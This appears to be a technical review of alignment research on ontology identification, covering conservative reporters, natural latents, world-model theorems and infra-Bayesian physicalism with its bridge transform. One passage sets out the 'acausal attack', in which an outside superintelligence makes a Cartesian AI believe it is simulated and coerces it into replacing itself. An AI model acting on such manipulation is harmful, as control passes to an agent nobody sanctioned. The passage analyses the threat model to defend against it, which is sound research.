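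An automated ontology identifier takes the labelled easy cases and a record of everything the predictor computes, and produces a reporter. The reporter might be as simple as a rule that answers yes whenever two particular neurons are active. It has to be conservative, meaning it never answers yes when the true answer is no, though it may answer no when the true answer is yes. It also has to be helpful, meaning it answers yes in at least one case outside the easy set. The identifier only has to succeed if some simple function of what the predictor computes could meet both requirements.

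Because the reporter is conservative, any yes it gives in a new case must be correct, so that case can join the labelled ones. One can then train another predictor, perhaps on different sensor data, and run the identifier on the larger set. The new reporter again answers yes in at least one new case. Combining the yes answers of several conservative reporters never introduces an error, so one can repeat the process. If a suitable predictor is always available while unlabelled cases remain, the process can stop only when every case has been answered correctly.

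Flint and co-authors find this conclusion hard to believe. They think people extend a concept to unfamiliar situations in ways that depend on their goals, but the labels contained only answers to factual questions. One example from the discussion under the article is an operation that turns a pet dog into its mirror image. The dog's organs all work, but its molecules are now mirror images of the normal ones, so its body can't use any food on Earth and it starves. A mirror-image diamond is as good as the original. To treat the two cases differently, a system would need to know what people want from dogs and diamonds. Flint and co-authors conclude that a safe identifier would extend its labels either not at all or very far. They suspect that no such identifier can exist but don't prove it.

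The article also doesn't prove that the repeated process would ever reach the hard cases. Each round needs to add only one new case, which could be a trivial variation on an old one, such as the same plan with another second of waiting at the end. The process could add such variations forever without reaching the hard cases.

One commenter replied that the true boundary of a concept may be partial. If someone takes a diamond apart and reassembles its atoms, there may be no fact about whether it is the same diamond. A reporter could answer the easy cases and some of the hard ones, and call the rest ambiguous. A planner could then choose a plan for which the answer is clearly yes. Another commenter argued that the reasoning starts with cases that have a definite answer, but the puzzle about values arises in cases that don't. Once those cases are included, there is no reason to expect that a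 suitable predictor will always be available.

The defence of the article is that a reporter also needs to know a lot about people's values to recognise when a case is ambiguous. A person who had never heard of left-handed and right-handed molecules would call the mirrored dog healthy, and that person's labels would contain no sign that mirroring a dog is more dangerous than rotating it. A partial boundary removes the paradox because the process no longer has to settle every case, but somebody still has to find a test that would identify the mirrored dog as ambiguous.

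### Natural latents

Some concepts may be easier to match than others. Wentworth observes that even an alien with a very different model would have reason to notice trees, because examining one tree gives information about the next. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which one agent's concept must have a counterpart in another's model. Its two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>, but use different latent variables to explain how the parts are related. Alice wants to be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one Bob uses.

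The answer involves two conditions on a latent variable Λ. Mediation means that the two parts are independent once the value of Λ is known. For example, rolls of a loaded die are independent given how the die is loaded. Redundancy means that each part is enough to determine Λ by itself, as any small patch of a photograph of a bicycle might reveal the bicycle's colour. In symbols,

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda),\qquad H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0$$

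where *H* is the entropy, which measures in bits how much uncertainty about Λ remains. A natural latent meets both conditions. In a gas at a steady temperature, two well-separated regions have the same temperature, and the movements of their molecules are otherwise almost independent. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent.

The central theorem is that any latent variable satisfying mediation determines every latent variable satisfying redundancy. Suppose Alice can calculate her variable from *X*<sub>1</sub> alone and also from *X*<sub>2</sub> alone. Given the value of Bob's variable, the two parts are independent, so the results of Alice's two calculations are independent as well. But they always agree, and independent results can always agree only if there is just one possible result. Bob's variable therefore determines Alice's.

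The proof of the converse is also short. Bob could use *X*<sub>1</sub> as his latent variable, because the two parts are trivially independent once *X*<sub>1</sub> is known. Alice's guarantee covers this choice only if *X*<sub>1</sub> determines her variable. Bob could also use *X*<sub>2</sub>, so *X*<sub>2</sub> must determine her variable too. So if Alice's variable satisfies mediation, it must also satisfy redundancy for the guarantee to hold.

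The results still hold approximately when the conditions are only approximately met. In an example by Wentworth and Lorell, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The two batches are independent given the bias. The second batch nearly always shows whether heads or tails was more common in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knew only the bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which was more common in the first batch.

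To apply the theorem to diamonds, let *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> be the two halves of a stone. Either half is enough to show whether the stone is diamond or glass. If an AI's latent variables account for everything the two halves have in common, they must determine whether the stone is diamond, even if the AI has never encountered the word. The theorem therefore gives us a reason to expect the concept in the AI's model, rather than just hoping it is there.

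But the same variables must also determine the stone's temperature and its mix of carbon isotopes, since the halves share those as well. The theorem doesn't specify which function of the variables people mean by "diamond", or whether a carbon-14 diamond should count. It also covers only what information the variables contain, so the function that extracts the answer might be extremely complicated. A direct translator might therefore exist but be much harder to learn than a human simulator.

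The assumptions exclude some of the cases that motivated the pointers problem. Alice and Bob must already divide that piece of the world into the same two parts and make the same predictions about them. This rules out, for example, a person who expects ghosts to move the furniture and an AI that doesn't. Exact natural latents are also rare, because two variables have one only if they are independent given some quantity that can be calculated from either of them. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes work on natural latents for having too few concrete examples and for connecting the mathematics to them too loosely.

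Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that different minds form similar concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have already singled out most of the possible meanings. Neural networks contain many structures that people can interpret, and different networks seem to develop similar internal representations. This makes it plausible that an AI would have concepts close to many ordinary human ones. It is weaker evidence that the concepts would match in unusual cases, where a small difference between two concepts could matter a great deal if an agent maximises one of them.

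### What a capable agent must represent

All of these proposals need the agent to have a model of the world that can be searched, not just learned habits. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved that an agent must have such a model to perform well on a wide enough range of tasks. Earlier theorems of this kind assumed that the agent did well on every task and never acted at random. Nayebi requires only a low average regret, where regret is the fraction by which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible chance.

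The proof uses tasks that work like bets. Each task specifies a state *s*, an action *a* and a possible next state *s*′ in a world with finitely many states that the agent can fully observe. The agent must bet on whether *n* attempts at *a* in state *s* will lead to *s*′ at most *k* times or more than *k* times, and then carry out the attempts. If the true probability of reaching *s*′ is 0.3 and *n* is 100, a good agent will bet on "more than *k*" when *k* is well below 30 and on "at most *k*" when it is well above. Somebody who saw only the bets could work out the probability from the value of *k* at which the agent switches.

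Averaged over all states and actions, the error of this estimate satisfies

$$\text{average error}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{1+2\gamma}{1-2\gamma}}\;\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\;+\;\frac{1+2\gamma}{4\gamma}\,\bar\delta\;+\;O\!\left(\frac1n\right)$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average regret and γ is any number between 0 and ½ that sets how clear-cut a bet must be before a wrong choice counts as costly. With γ = ¼, an average regret of 1% and 10,000 attempts per bet, the first two terms add up to about 0.03. The last term becomes negligible as *n* grows. With only one attempt per bet, the theorem doesn't require an accurate model, which fits the fact that simple habits can be enough for short tasks.

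Even a perfect set of these probabilities leaves out some facts that a goal might refer to. For example, a disease might have a 50% recovery rate both with and without treatment. The treatment might do nothing, or it might save everyone who would have died and kill everyone who would have recovered. The probabilities are the same in both cases, but only in the second would treatment have killed an untreated patient who recovered. Nayebi uses a pair of models with this structure to show that an agent can do well on the bets without representing what would have happened otherwise.

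The conclusions are weaker when the agent can't see the whole state of the world. Its memory must distinguish histories that lead to different predictions on the tasks. But different hidden processes can produce the same behaviour on every task up to a given length, so we can't tell from low regret which hidden process the agent has represented. Nayebi also proves that two agents with vanishing regret and no unnecessary memory must share the distinctions that matter for their decisions, up to a reversible relabelling.

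A world model of this kind doesn't necessarily contain the human concept of diamond. In the fully visible case, the states are given from the start, and the theorem recovers only the probabilities of moving between them. Diamond would be some group of those states, and no task in the proof requires the agent to identify that group. In the partly hidden case, an agent needs to distinguish diamond from glass only if some task depends on the difference. If it does distinguish them, the theorem allows any labels, so people still have to find out which part of its memory represents diamond.

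An agent's concept of diamond can be tested with questions, but correct answers may prove less than they would for a person. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exams written for people are valid tests of a language model only if it misunderstands concepts in the ways that people do. A jewellery exam covers the mistakes that jewellers make, so a model could pass it and still count as diamond some arrangement of carbon that no jeweller has seen. An agent that maximised diamond according to that model might fill the world with that arrangement.

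## Why value might attach to computations

Both approaches so far start with a goal and then look for what it refers to in a model of physics. In their 2021 work on infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy and Appel instead decide what a goal can refer to before the agent has learned any physics, and they choose computations. An agent that wanted diamonds would then want the universe to run certain programs. Their argument begins with how bridge rules affect an agent like AIXI.

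### What a bridge rule costs

The laws of physics don't single out any observer, so each hypothesis of a Cartesian agent must also include a bridge rule that translates physical states into the agent's observations. In an AXRP interview with Daniel Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy observed that physicists apply Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, only to the laws. The laws may be short and elegant, but she called the translation from quantum fields to pixels "something monstrous". Kosoy and Appel think the bridge rule probably takes more bits to describe than the laws do.

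In AIXI, every extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight, so the true hypothesis, which needs many extra bits, starts with a heavy penalty. The agent also initially assigns about the same probability to being a clump of dust in outer space as to being a robot, because picking out either one takes about the same number of bits.

Kosoy and Appel give two reasons why the agent may not learn its bridge rule soon, even though Solomonoff's method needs only a limited number of mistakes to catch up with any given program. The first is a game in which the agent must guess a password and a wrong guess earns nothing. There are about a million passwords with 20 binary digits and about a billion with 30, so the learning time grows much faster than the length of what the agent has to learn. This is a worst case, because a wrong guess reveals almost nothing about the password, while every camera frame carries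 some information about the bridge rule. The second reason, which is more convincing, is that the few hypotheses left after the agent has discarded the poor predictors may agree about nearly everything it sees. The agent then gets little evidence to choose between them and has to rely on their initial weights.

Suppose somebody throws a towel over the camera and every pixel goes black. The normal hypothesis is that physics carries on as before. Another is that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, doubles when every pixel is black. No scientist would take the second hypothesis seriously, but a Cartesian agent describes the world through its pixels, so "all pixels black" is a very short description. If this exception added 20 bits to the description of physics, the agent would give the strange hypothesis about a millionth of the weight of the normal one,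 and nothing it saw before the towel landed could reduce that share. A doubt of one in a million may be harmless, but the agent will have a similar doubt about every event that is easy to describe in pixels, and the doubt will be larger when the exception is shorter to describe.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), a revised version of the theory, calls this the problem of privilege and describes it as the main reason for developing infra-Bayesian physicalism. The same exception would be very long in the language of physics, because it would have to specify which object in the universe is the camera.

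A Cartesian agent also can't reason properly about its own origins. People count the theory of evolution's explanation of why they exist as evidence for the theory. They can then use the theory elsewhere, for example to predict that heavy use of antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria. Each of a Cartesian agent's hypotheses is a program that sends it observations, so the agent exists under all of them, and none gains any weight by explaining why. The agent could still learn from experiments that bacteria evolve, but it couldn't use its own existence as evidence.

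Kosoy and Appel call the last problem an acausal attack because the attacker has no physical contact with its target. Kosoy credits Paul Christiano with describing it. In their example, Kappa is a superintelligent Cartesian AI in our universe, and Mu is a superintelligent agent in a hypothetical one. Mu wants to influence our universe, so it simulates Kappa's surroundings. It writes the resulting observations somewhere easy to describe in the basic physics of its own universe, such as the spins of certain electrons.

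Kappa now has two hypotheses that fit everything it has seen. The hypothesis that it is in our universe needs a long bridge rule to pick out its camera, while the hypothesis that it is in Mu's simulation needs only a short rule for reading the spins. If the simulation hypothesis is 100 bits shorter, Kappa will consider it 2<sup>100</sup> (about 10<sup>30</sup>) times as likely.

Mu can then make the simulation depart from our reality whenever it chooses. For example, wonderful things might happen in the simulation if Kappa replaces itself with a different AI, and horrible things if it refuses. Kappa believes it is in the simulation, so it replaces itself both there and in our universe. The wonderful things never happen here, which refutes the simulation hypothesis, but by then the new AI is in control. Filan added that Mu could threaten a disaster if Kappa ever departs from a fixed course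 of action. Kappa would never depart from it, and so would never find out that the threat was empty.

This attack requires Kappa to understand in some detail what an agent like Mu would want. The figure of 100 bits is an illustration, and the simulation hypothesis must also include the laws of Mu's universe, which could cancel out the saving. Kosoy admits that the problem seems absurd at first, but she has found it more convincing the more she has thought about it.

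Kosoy and Appel instead propose a physicalist agent, whose hypotheses describe the universe from no particular point of view. The agent knows its own source code. For each hypothesis, it works out whether the universe would run that code and with what inputs, and it should expect to observe those inputs. The bridge transform, defined in the next section, makes this procedure precise. An exception for black pixels would now require about as many bits as the agent's entire source code. A universe in which the code never runs has almost no effect on the agent's decisions, so theories that explain the agent's existence gain influence. Mu could still attack, but it would lose the advantage of a shorter bridge rule.

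Some Cartesian agents might come to reason like this without being designed to. AIXI couldn't, because a physicalist hypothesis refers to the agent's source code, and AIXI's code would be infinitely long. But Kosoy told Filan that an agent with access to a computer might be able to run a short version of its own code there and build the hypothesis from that. This would lessen some of the problems. Kosoy and Appel expected a physicalist agent to learn faster but hadn't proved it.

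### Maps from physics to value

An agent that has no bridge rule for its observations may still need one for its goal. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, each hypothesis brings its own set Φ of physical states, which might be arrangements of atoms under one hypothesis and quantum fields under another. A goal about paperclips does not apply directly to either. The designer could require every hypothesis to include an axiological map

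$$\nu:\Phi\to\Phi_0$$

where Φ<sub>0</sub> is a fixed set of states described in terms of paperclips. The agent would then apply its goal to ν(*x*) whenever it believed the physical state was *x*.

Kosoy and Appel object that ν is a bridge rule under another name. Any hypothesis about quantum fields would have to contain instructions for finding the paperclips. It would then take only a few more bits to add that the fine-structure constant doubles if all the paperclips are red. This is the same problem as in the example of the towel over the camera, but with paperclips instead of pixels.

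Mu's attack also has a counterpart. Mu could write a description of our world, in terms of paperclips, into the smallest parts of its own universe. A hypothesis about Mu's universe would then need a much shorter map to find the paperclips than the true hypothesis would. The agent would come to believe that the paperclips it cares about are in Mu's universe.

This argument is strongest if each hypothesis can supply its own map. In de Blanc's method, a fixed formula computes the map from the two models, so a hypothesis can't gain weight by including a convenient map. Mu could still try to arrange its universe to make the formula give the result it wanted, but that would be harder. But the designer would need a formula that works for any physics the agent might discover, and de Blanc's formula can mistranslate goals even between models with two or three states.

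### A domain that every hypothesis shares

The agent could do without such maps if its goal applied to something that appears in every hypothesis. Observations meet this requirement for a single agent, but not for two agents with different sensors. In *ELK Thought Dump* (2022), Abram Demski says that an agent has a first-person perspective when it judges truth only by how well it predicts its observations. Each such agent develops a private language for what it observes, which cannot express truths about people or objects outside it, and Demski concludes that the agents cannot communicate. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* explains that the rewards of two Cartesian agents are functions on different sets, so it is hard even to define what it would mean for an AI to have the same goal as its user.

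Programs can supply a common set of things for agents to value. Seven times nine is 63 whether the world consists of atoms or fields. A computational universe assigns an output to every program under consideration, and only one assignment is correct. Hypotheses about physics can still disagree about which of these programs the world runs. Roughly speaking, the world runs a program if the world would have been different had the program's output been different. For example, if somebody multiplies seven by nine on a working calculator, the number on the screen depends on the answer. In Kosoy and Appel's theory, the loss function depends only on the outputs of programs and on which facts about those outputs the physical world reflects. Any two physicalist agents that consider the same programs can therefore have the same loss function.

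Agents that share a loss function may still have different beliefs. An AI that shared its user's goal but wrongly believed it was in a simulation could still do great harm. In a conversation with Filan, Kosoy conjectured that physicalist agents in the same universe would agree when they had the same evidence, because none of them gives special status to its own point of view.

The argument shows that computations would suffice, but it doesn't rule out alternatives. For instance, a designer might define goals over mathematical structures in general, including those that no computer could calculate.

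### The computationalist stance

Kosoy and Appel conclude that value belongs to the computations that physical processes carry out, not to the physical states themselves. They call this the computationalist stance. To give an agent the goal of making diamond, the designer chooses a theory of physics in which "diamond" is clearly defined and writes a program that simulates it. The agent then wants the universe to run that simulation with a lot of diamond in it. For a selfish agent, the program is its own source code, and the agent might want the universe to run that code with the inputs it would receive while taking a nice bath.

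A sufficiently detailed simulation of a diamond would satisfy the diamond maximiser, but a photograph would not, because it doesn't carry out the behaviour of carbon atoms. Kosoy accepts that on this view there is no difference between a thing and a simulation of it. Filan asked about a quantum universe containing a computer that simulates classical physics, and a classical universe containing a computer that simulates quantum physics. Kosoy agreed that a physicalist agent's loss function couldn't really distinguish between the two. Filan also imagined somebody who wants chairs if the world is classical and sofas if it is quantum. A physicalist agent can't have that preference.

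Whether this is acceptable depends on the goal. Someone who wanted diamonds for drilling would have no use for simulated ones. Adding the drill and the rock to the program wouldn't help, because the agent could simulate those too. The stance is more attractive for goals about people, if one thinks that a simulated person can suffer as much as any other. An agent with such a goal would also have to care about people it simulated while thinking. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* counts this as an advantage, but concedes that the agent might then avoid some of the simulations it needs in order to learn.

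The number of copies also stops mattering. Kosoy gives the example of an AI running on two servers in different rooms, which most people would count as two copies. The count becomes unclear if the servers stand side by side, or if a single computer calculates every byte twice to catch errors, and using thicker wires surely doesn't add copies. For Kosoy, the universe either runs a computation with a given input or doesn't. This avoids the counting problem, but it also means that a second, identical happy life adds nothing, which many people would dispute.

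Kosoy later renamed the theory formal computational realism, partly to bring it closer to the vocabulary of academic philosophy. She thinks one could even see it as a rejection of physicalism, because it treats a physical theory as meaningless unless it is combined with beliefs about computable mathematics. In her opinion, the closest existing views are ontic structural realism, which holds that the world consists fundamentally of structure instead of objects, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi's information realism. Both are views about what exists, so a person could accept either and still value a diamond's physical properties, such as its ability to scratch glass.

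### Preferences about how programs run

The idea of a goal about programs is older than Kosoy and Appel's theory. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai described what people later called updateless decision theory. The agent is a program *S* that receives an input *X*, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must choose an output *Y*. Its designer gives it a list of programs *P*<sub>1</sub>, *P*<sub>2</sub>, … that it cares about. Some of them call *S* as a subroutine, so the choice of *Y* affects how they run. Writing *E<sub>i</sub>* for the execution history of *P<sub>i</sub>*, which is a record of everything the program does, the agent chooses

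$$Y^*=\arg\max_Y\sum_{\langle E_1,E_2,\ldots\rangle}P_Y(\langle E_1,E_2,\ldots\rangle)\;U(\langle E_1,E_2,\ldots\rangle)$$

Here *P<sub>Y</sub>* is the agent's belief about how the programs would run if it returned *Y*, and *U* is the utility of the programs running that way.

Dai gives the example of counterfactual mugging. An agent has $100, and Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a coin. On heads, Omega asks for the $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Dai writes this situation as a short program with a variable for the agent's balance. If the predictor is perfect, an agent that pays ends with $0 or $10,100, for an average of $5,050, while one that refuses always ends with $100, so the agent should pay. Its utility depends directly on the balance in the program, and it can care about that balance without observing it.

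Dai applied the same idea to the physical world by treating the universe as a program that contains *S*. If the agent doesn't know which program the universe is, its designer must state preferences about all the candidates. Dai said that faithfully translating preferences about the physical world into this form was a major open problem. *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT* (2011) explains that this is hard because nobody yet knows the true physics. The agent would therefore have to recognise people, or even something as simple as a paperclip, in the records of programs that could represent the world in any way.

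*Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* (2015) came closer to the computationalist stance. Its example is an agent that wants gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid in the Game of Life. The agent looks for places where the physical universe follows the game's rules and tries to fill them with gliders, without assuming that it lives in the game itself. This requires an encoding that translates between histories of the universe and histories of the grid. The post argues that the choice of encoding makes little difference, because changing it is equivalent to changing the probabilities by a bounded factor. But the bound grows exponentially with the number of bits needed to describe the change, so even a 100-bit change allows a factor of about 10<sup>30</sup>.

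A commenter pointed out that the universe might contain the Game of Life only as software on a computer. Building an encoding that could find the gliders there would already solve most of the problem. One could also read some random noise as a history of the game.

Kosoy and Appel's main change is to replace the encoding with a general definition of what it means for the universe to run a program. The designer writes one program for the concept, and the definition determines where that program runs, so the designer no longer has to state a preference about every possible physics, as in Dai's approach.

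### What is left for the designer to choose

When a reader asked how the theory solves ontology identification, Kosoy replied that it does so by asserting which ontology is correct. That ontology consists of the outputs of programs and the facts about them that the physical world reflects. The set of physical states mainly helps determine which hypotheses count as simple. It is not part of the solution, and Kosoy thought it might be possible to remove it from the theory.

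This answers one part of the problem. When the agent replaces its model of physics, its goal still refers to the same things, so the agent doesn't need to translate the goal, only to check again whether the world runs the program. The theory also allows a concept to refer to nothing. If the designer's program describes witches in enough detail, including their spells, the agent can consider a world in which nothing runs it, although in the first version of the theory the agent can never be certain of that. The detail is necessary because a program that contained only the pattern of illness and quarantine in the village would run wherever there were germs, and the agent would mistake germs for witches, as it would under de Blanc's method.

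The other part of the problem becomes choosing the program. Kosoy and Appel say that one could define diamond using classical physics or using the quantum mechanics of molecules. The two definitions might agree in our universe and differ in others, and they think neither is the right one. They compare this to the philosopher Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. The theory doesn't determine whether that liquid should count as water.

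If the designer who had never heard of isotopes writes a program that represents carbon atoms as solid balls with four bonds, a carbon-14 diamond will probably count as a diamond. Another designer, who knew about isotopes and disliked radioactivity, would write a different program. Each designer decides whether carbon-14 diamonds count by choosing a program, but the first still does so without knowing it.

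A designer must also decide how closely the world has to match the program. Over thousands of years carbon-14 decays into nitrogen, which could not happen in a program with indestructible atoms. The commenter on the glider maximiser raised a similar worry about a computer running the Game of Life. If a cosmic ray flipped one cell, the machine's history as a whole would no longer match the program, even if every later step followed the rules exactly. If the designer wants the stone or the machine to count anyway, the program has to include some tolerance for such mismatches.

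These choices are manageable for diamond, which has a short definition. Kosoy and Appel suggest that a loss function for human values could use a "theory of people" implicit in our brains. This theory would have to specify what counts as a person and which changes a person can survive, and no designer has it written as a program.

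## Determining which computations the physical world runs

Roughly, the world runs a program if the world would have been different had the program's output been different. An agent whose goal refers to programs needs a more exact test. Kosoy and Appel's test is the bridge transform, which takes a joint belief about programs and physics and returns a belief about which computations physics runs.

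### Programs, physical states and recorded facts

The starting point is a list of programs, each with its input already filled in, so that "7 × 9" and "7 × 8" are separate programs. Γ is the set of all computational universes γ for this list. Ten programs that each answer yes or no give 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, universes. An agent that hasn't run the programs can't tell which universe is correct, so it has to reason about all of them.

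Some programs never finish, so they never produce an output. Kosoy told Filan that this is not a problem. Each computational universe assigns such a program an output anyway, and nothing the agent observes can confirm or contradict that output.

Each state *x* in a hypothesis's set Φ of physical states is a complete history of the physical world. (Quantum theory needs a special construction, which a later section describes.)

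A physical history can also carry information about programs. Let α be the set of computational universes that the history leaves open. If every universe in α assigns 63 to the program "7 × 9", the history determines the answer, and the computation is realised. If some universes in α assign 63 and others 64, nothing in the history depends on the answer, so nobody worked it out on a calculator or in their head, or laid 63 tiles in seven rows of nine. A smaller α means that the history records more facts, which Kosoy describes as the facts that physics "knows".

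A history can record part of an answer, for example that the product of two large numbers is odd but not what the product is. In that case, α contains every universe with an odd product. A history can also record a relation between programs. Suppose a lamp lights only when two yes-or-no programs give the same answer, and the physical state describes only the lamp. If the lamp is lit, α contains the universe where both answers are yes and the universe where both are no. The programs' agreement is then realised, though neither program is realised by itself. For this reason, Kosoy and Appel use sets of universes instead of a simple list of running programs.

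### Beliefs as sets of contributions

A contribution is like a probability distribution, except that its numbers may add up to less than one. For example, a contribution could give 0.6 to "green" and 0.3 to "red". The agent's belief is a set of contributions that contains every mixture and limit of its members, and any contribution smaller than a member.

The agent judges a belief Θ by its worst case, which is the highest expected loss that any contribution θ in the set allows:

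$$\Theta(L)=\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\sum_x\theta(x)\,L(x)$$

If losses are never negative, a smaller contribution can't have a higher expected loss than a larger one, so including smaller contributions doesn't change the worst case. Kosoy and Appel need them because defining the transform involves deleting some cases, and the remaining probabilities then no longer add up to one.

A physicalist hypothesis is a belief of this kind about pairs (γ, *x*), in which γ and *x* usually depend on each other. Someone who types 7 × 9 into a calculator they trust may not know the answer or what the screen will show, but they know the two will match. Kosoy calls this dependence "entanglement" and told Filan that the theory would not work without it, because the agent uses it to determine which computations are running.

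### The definition

The bridge transform of Θ, written Br(Θ), is a belief about triples (γ, α, *x*), which say what the programs output, which facts about them physics records, and what the physical state is. A contribution θ belongs to Br(Θ) if it meets two conditions:

$$\text{(1)}\quad\theta(\gamma,\alpha,x)>0\ \text{ only if }\ \gamma\in\alpha$$

$$\text{(2)}\quad\theta_s\in\Theta\ \text{ for every }\ s:\Gamma\to\Gamma,\quad\text{where}\quad\theta_s(\gamma',x)=\sum_{\alpha\,\ni\,\gamma'}\ \sum_{\gamma\,:\,s(\gamma)=\gamma'}\theta(\gamma,\alpha,x)$$

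Condition 1 requires the recorded facts to be true. Physics can't have ruled out the computational universe that is actually correct.

Condition 2 describes a test that uses any rule *s* that replaces each computational universe with another one or with itself. The test applies *s* to γ, leaves the recorded facts and the physical state unchanged, and deletes every case in which the new universe conflicts with the recorded facts. It then ignores α, and the remaining contribution over programs and physics must be one that the agent's original belief Θ already allowed. This means that one may change the outputs of programs freely, as long as the facts recorded in physics stay true, and the result must still be something the agent considered possible.

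Suppose the agent thinks the answer to the program "7 × 9" is 63 or 64 but has no idea which. It believes the calculator works, so Θ allows an answer of 63 with "63" on the screen and an answer of 64 with "64" on the screen, and rules out any mismatch.

One possible claim is that the screen shows "63" but physics leaves both answers open. Changing the answer to 64 doesn't conflict with the recorded facts, so the test keeps the case. The result is a calculator that shows "63" when the answer is 64, which Θ rules out, so the claim fails. Another possible claim is that the screen shows "63" and physics records that the answer is 63. Changing the answer to 64 conflicts with the record, so the test deletes the case. This leaves only the empty contribution, which Θ always allows, so the claim passes and the agent concludes that the world has computed 7 × 9.

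If the display is dead, the screen stays blank whatever the answer is, so the claim that physics leaves both answers open also passes. Changing 63 to 64 produces a blank screen and an answer of 64, a combination the agent already considered possible. The claim that physics records the answer passes as well, for the same reason as before. The transform's result is therefore that the calculation may or may not be running. This is reasonable, because the chip behind a dead display could still be doing the multiplication, and a description of the world that mentions only the screen would leave this out.

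### One program and a lamp

Physical evidence about a program is often inconclusive. Suppose a program outputs either 0 or 1, and a lamp is either green or red. The lamp is green with probability 0.9 if the output is 0, and with probability 0.3 if the output is 1. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output.

Let *u*(green) be the probability that the lamp is green and the program is unrealised, and define *u*(red) similarly. In these cases physics leaves both outputs open, so the cases remain possible however the output is changed. Changing every output to 0 must give a result that Θ allows. Θ allows green a probability of at most 0.9 when the output is 0, so *u*(green) is at most 0.9. Changing every output to 1 lowers this limit to 0.3. The same two changes limit *u*(red) to 0.1 and 0.7 respectively. All four limits must hold, so *u*(green) is at most 0.3, *u*(red) is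 at most 0.1, and the program is unrealised with a probability of at most 0.4.

Kosoy and Appel express this with the total variation distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are:

$$d=\tfrac12\sum_x|\phi_0(x)-\phi_1(x)|=\tfrac12\big(|0.9-0.3|+|0.1-0.7|\big)=0.6$$

Here φ<sub>0</sub> and φ<sub>1</sub> are the distributions over physical states for the two outputs. The highest probability that the program is unrealised is always 1 − *d*.

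One can picture the lamp as a machine that runs the program 60% of the time and shows green for 0 and red for 1. The other 40% of the time, it shows green with probability ¾ regardless of the program. An output of 0 then gives green with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × ¾ = 0.9, and an output of 1 gives green with probability 0.4 × ¾ = 0.3. A machine that ran the program less often could not produce these probabilities.

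| Chance of green if the output is 0 | Chance of green if the output is 1 | Distance *d* | Highest probability that the program is unrealised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the top row, the lamp behaves the same way whatever the output is, so the program may not be running at all. In the bottom row, the colour reveals the output, so the program is certainly running. In the third row, the lamp gives the wrong colour one time in ten. This guarantees only that the program runs at least 80% of the time, because the lamp could ignore the program the other 20% of the time and pick a colour at random, which would be wrong on half of those occasions.

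The same test finds which inputs the world runs the agent's own source code on, and so what the agent should expect to see. Kosoy gave Filan the example of checking whether a hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. The program to test is the agent's code with "red room" as its input, which outputs whether to lift the left hand or the right. If the physical world looks different depending on that output, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. A hypothesis can also have the world run the code on both "red room" and "green room", and it then predicts that the agent will see both, in different branches of its life.

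### Why one probability distribution is not enough

Giving the agent an ordinary probability for each output would be simpler, but the transform would then classify practically every program as running, whatever the physical world is like.

In the example of the calculator with the dead display, suppose the agent gives the answers 63 and 64 a probability of one half each. The claim that the calculation is certainly unrealised should pass, because physics has no connection to the answer. But it fails, because changing every answer to 63 gives 63 a probability of one, and the agent's belief allows it only one half. The only contributions adding up to one that pass are those in which the world has computed 7 × 9, even though the screen is blank. With Knightian uncertainty, Θ contains every probability for 63 from zero to one, so changing the answer never takes the agent outside what it considered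 possible.

The agent's choices would go wrong as well. To evaluate lifting its left hand, the agent keeps only the contributions in which its own program never outputs anything else. Suppose it initially assigned an ordinary probability of 0.1 to lifting its left hand. The contributions it kept would add up to at most 0.1, and the missing 0.9 would count as zero loss, so the loss from lifting the left hand would look at least ten times smaller than it was. The agent would tend to prefer the actions it had considered least likely. If it instead has Knightian uncertainty about its own behaviour, it can find contributions that add up to one for every option.

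The theory therefore depends on imprecise probability more heavily than most applications do. A statistician can replace a set of distributions with its average and lose only some caution, but here averaging would remove the distinction between programs that run and programs that don't.

### How the transform behaves

Kosoy and Appel proved several results about the transform for finite sets of programs and states. The most basic is that ignoring the recorded facts gives back the original belief Θ, so the transform never changes the agent's beliefs about programs or physics.

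The transform is also idempotent, which means that applying it twice gives the same answer as applying it once. For the second application, one keeps only the record of which facts about programs each physical state contained, and treats this record as if it were the physical world. The answer stays the same, as it should if the record contains all the information about programs that was in the physical states.

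Refinement concerns how the transform's output changes when the agent learns more. If the agent rules out some of the contributions in Θ, the output allows fewer possibilities too. If the agent adopts a more detailed description of the physical world that agrees with the old one, the computations that were certainly running still are, and it may become certain that others are running too. For example, an agent that starts to describe the calculator's chip as well as its screen may find that the chip was multiplying even though the screen was dead.

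A more detailed physical state doesn't always reveal more computations. Suppose someone copies the number on a working screen onto paper in ink of a random colour. The colour adds detail, but it depends on programs only through the number on the screen, and Kosoy and Appel proved that such details never reveal a new computation.

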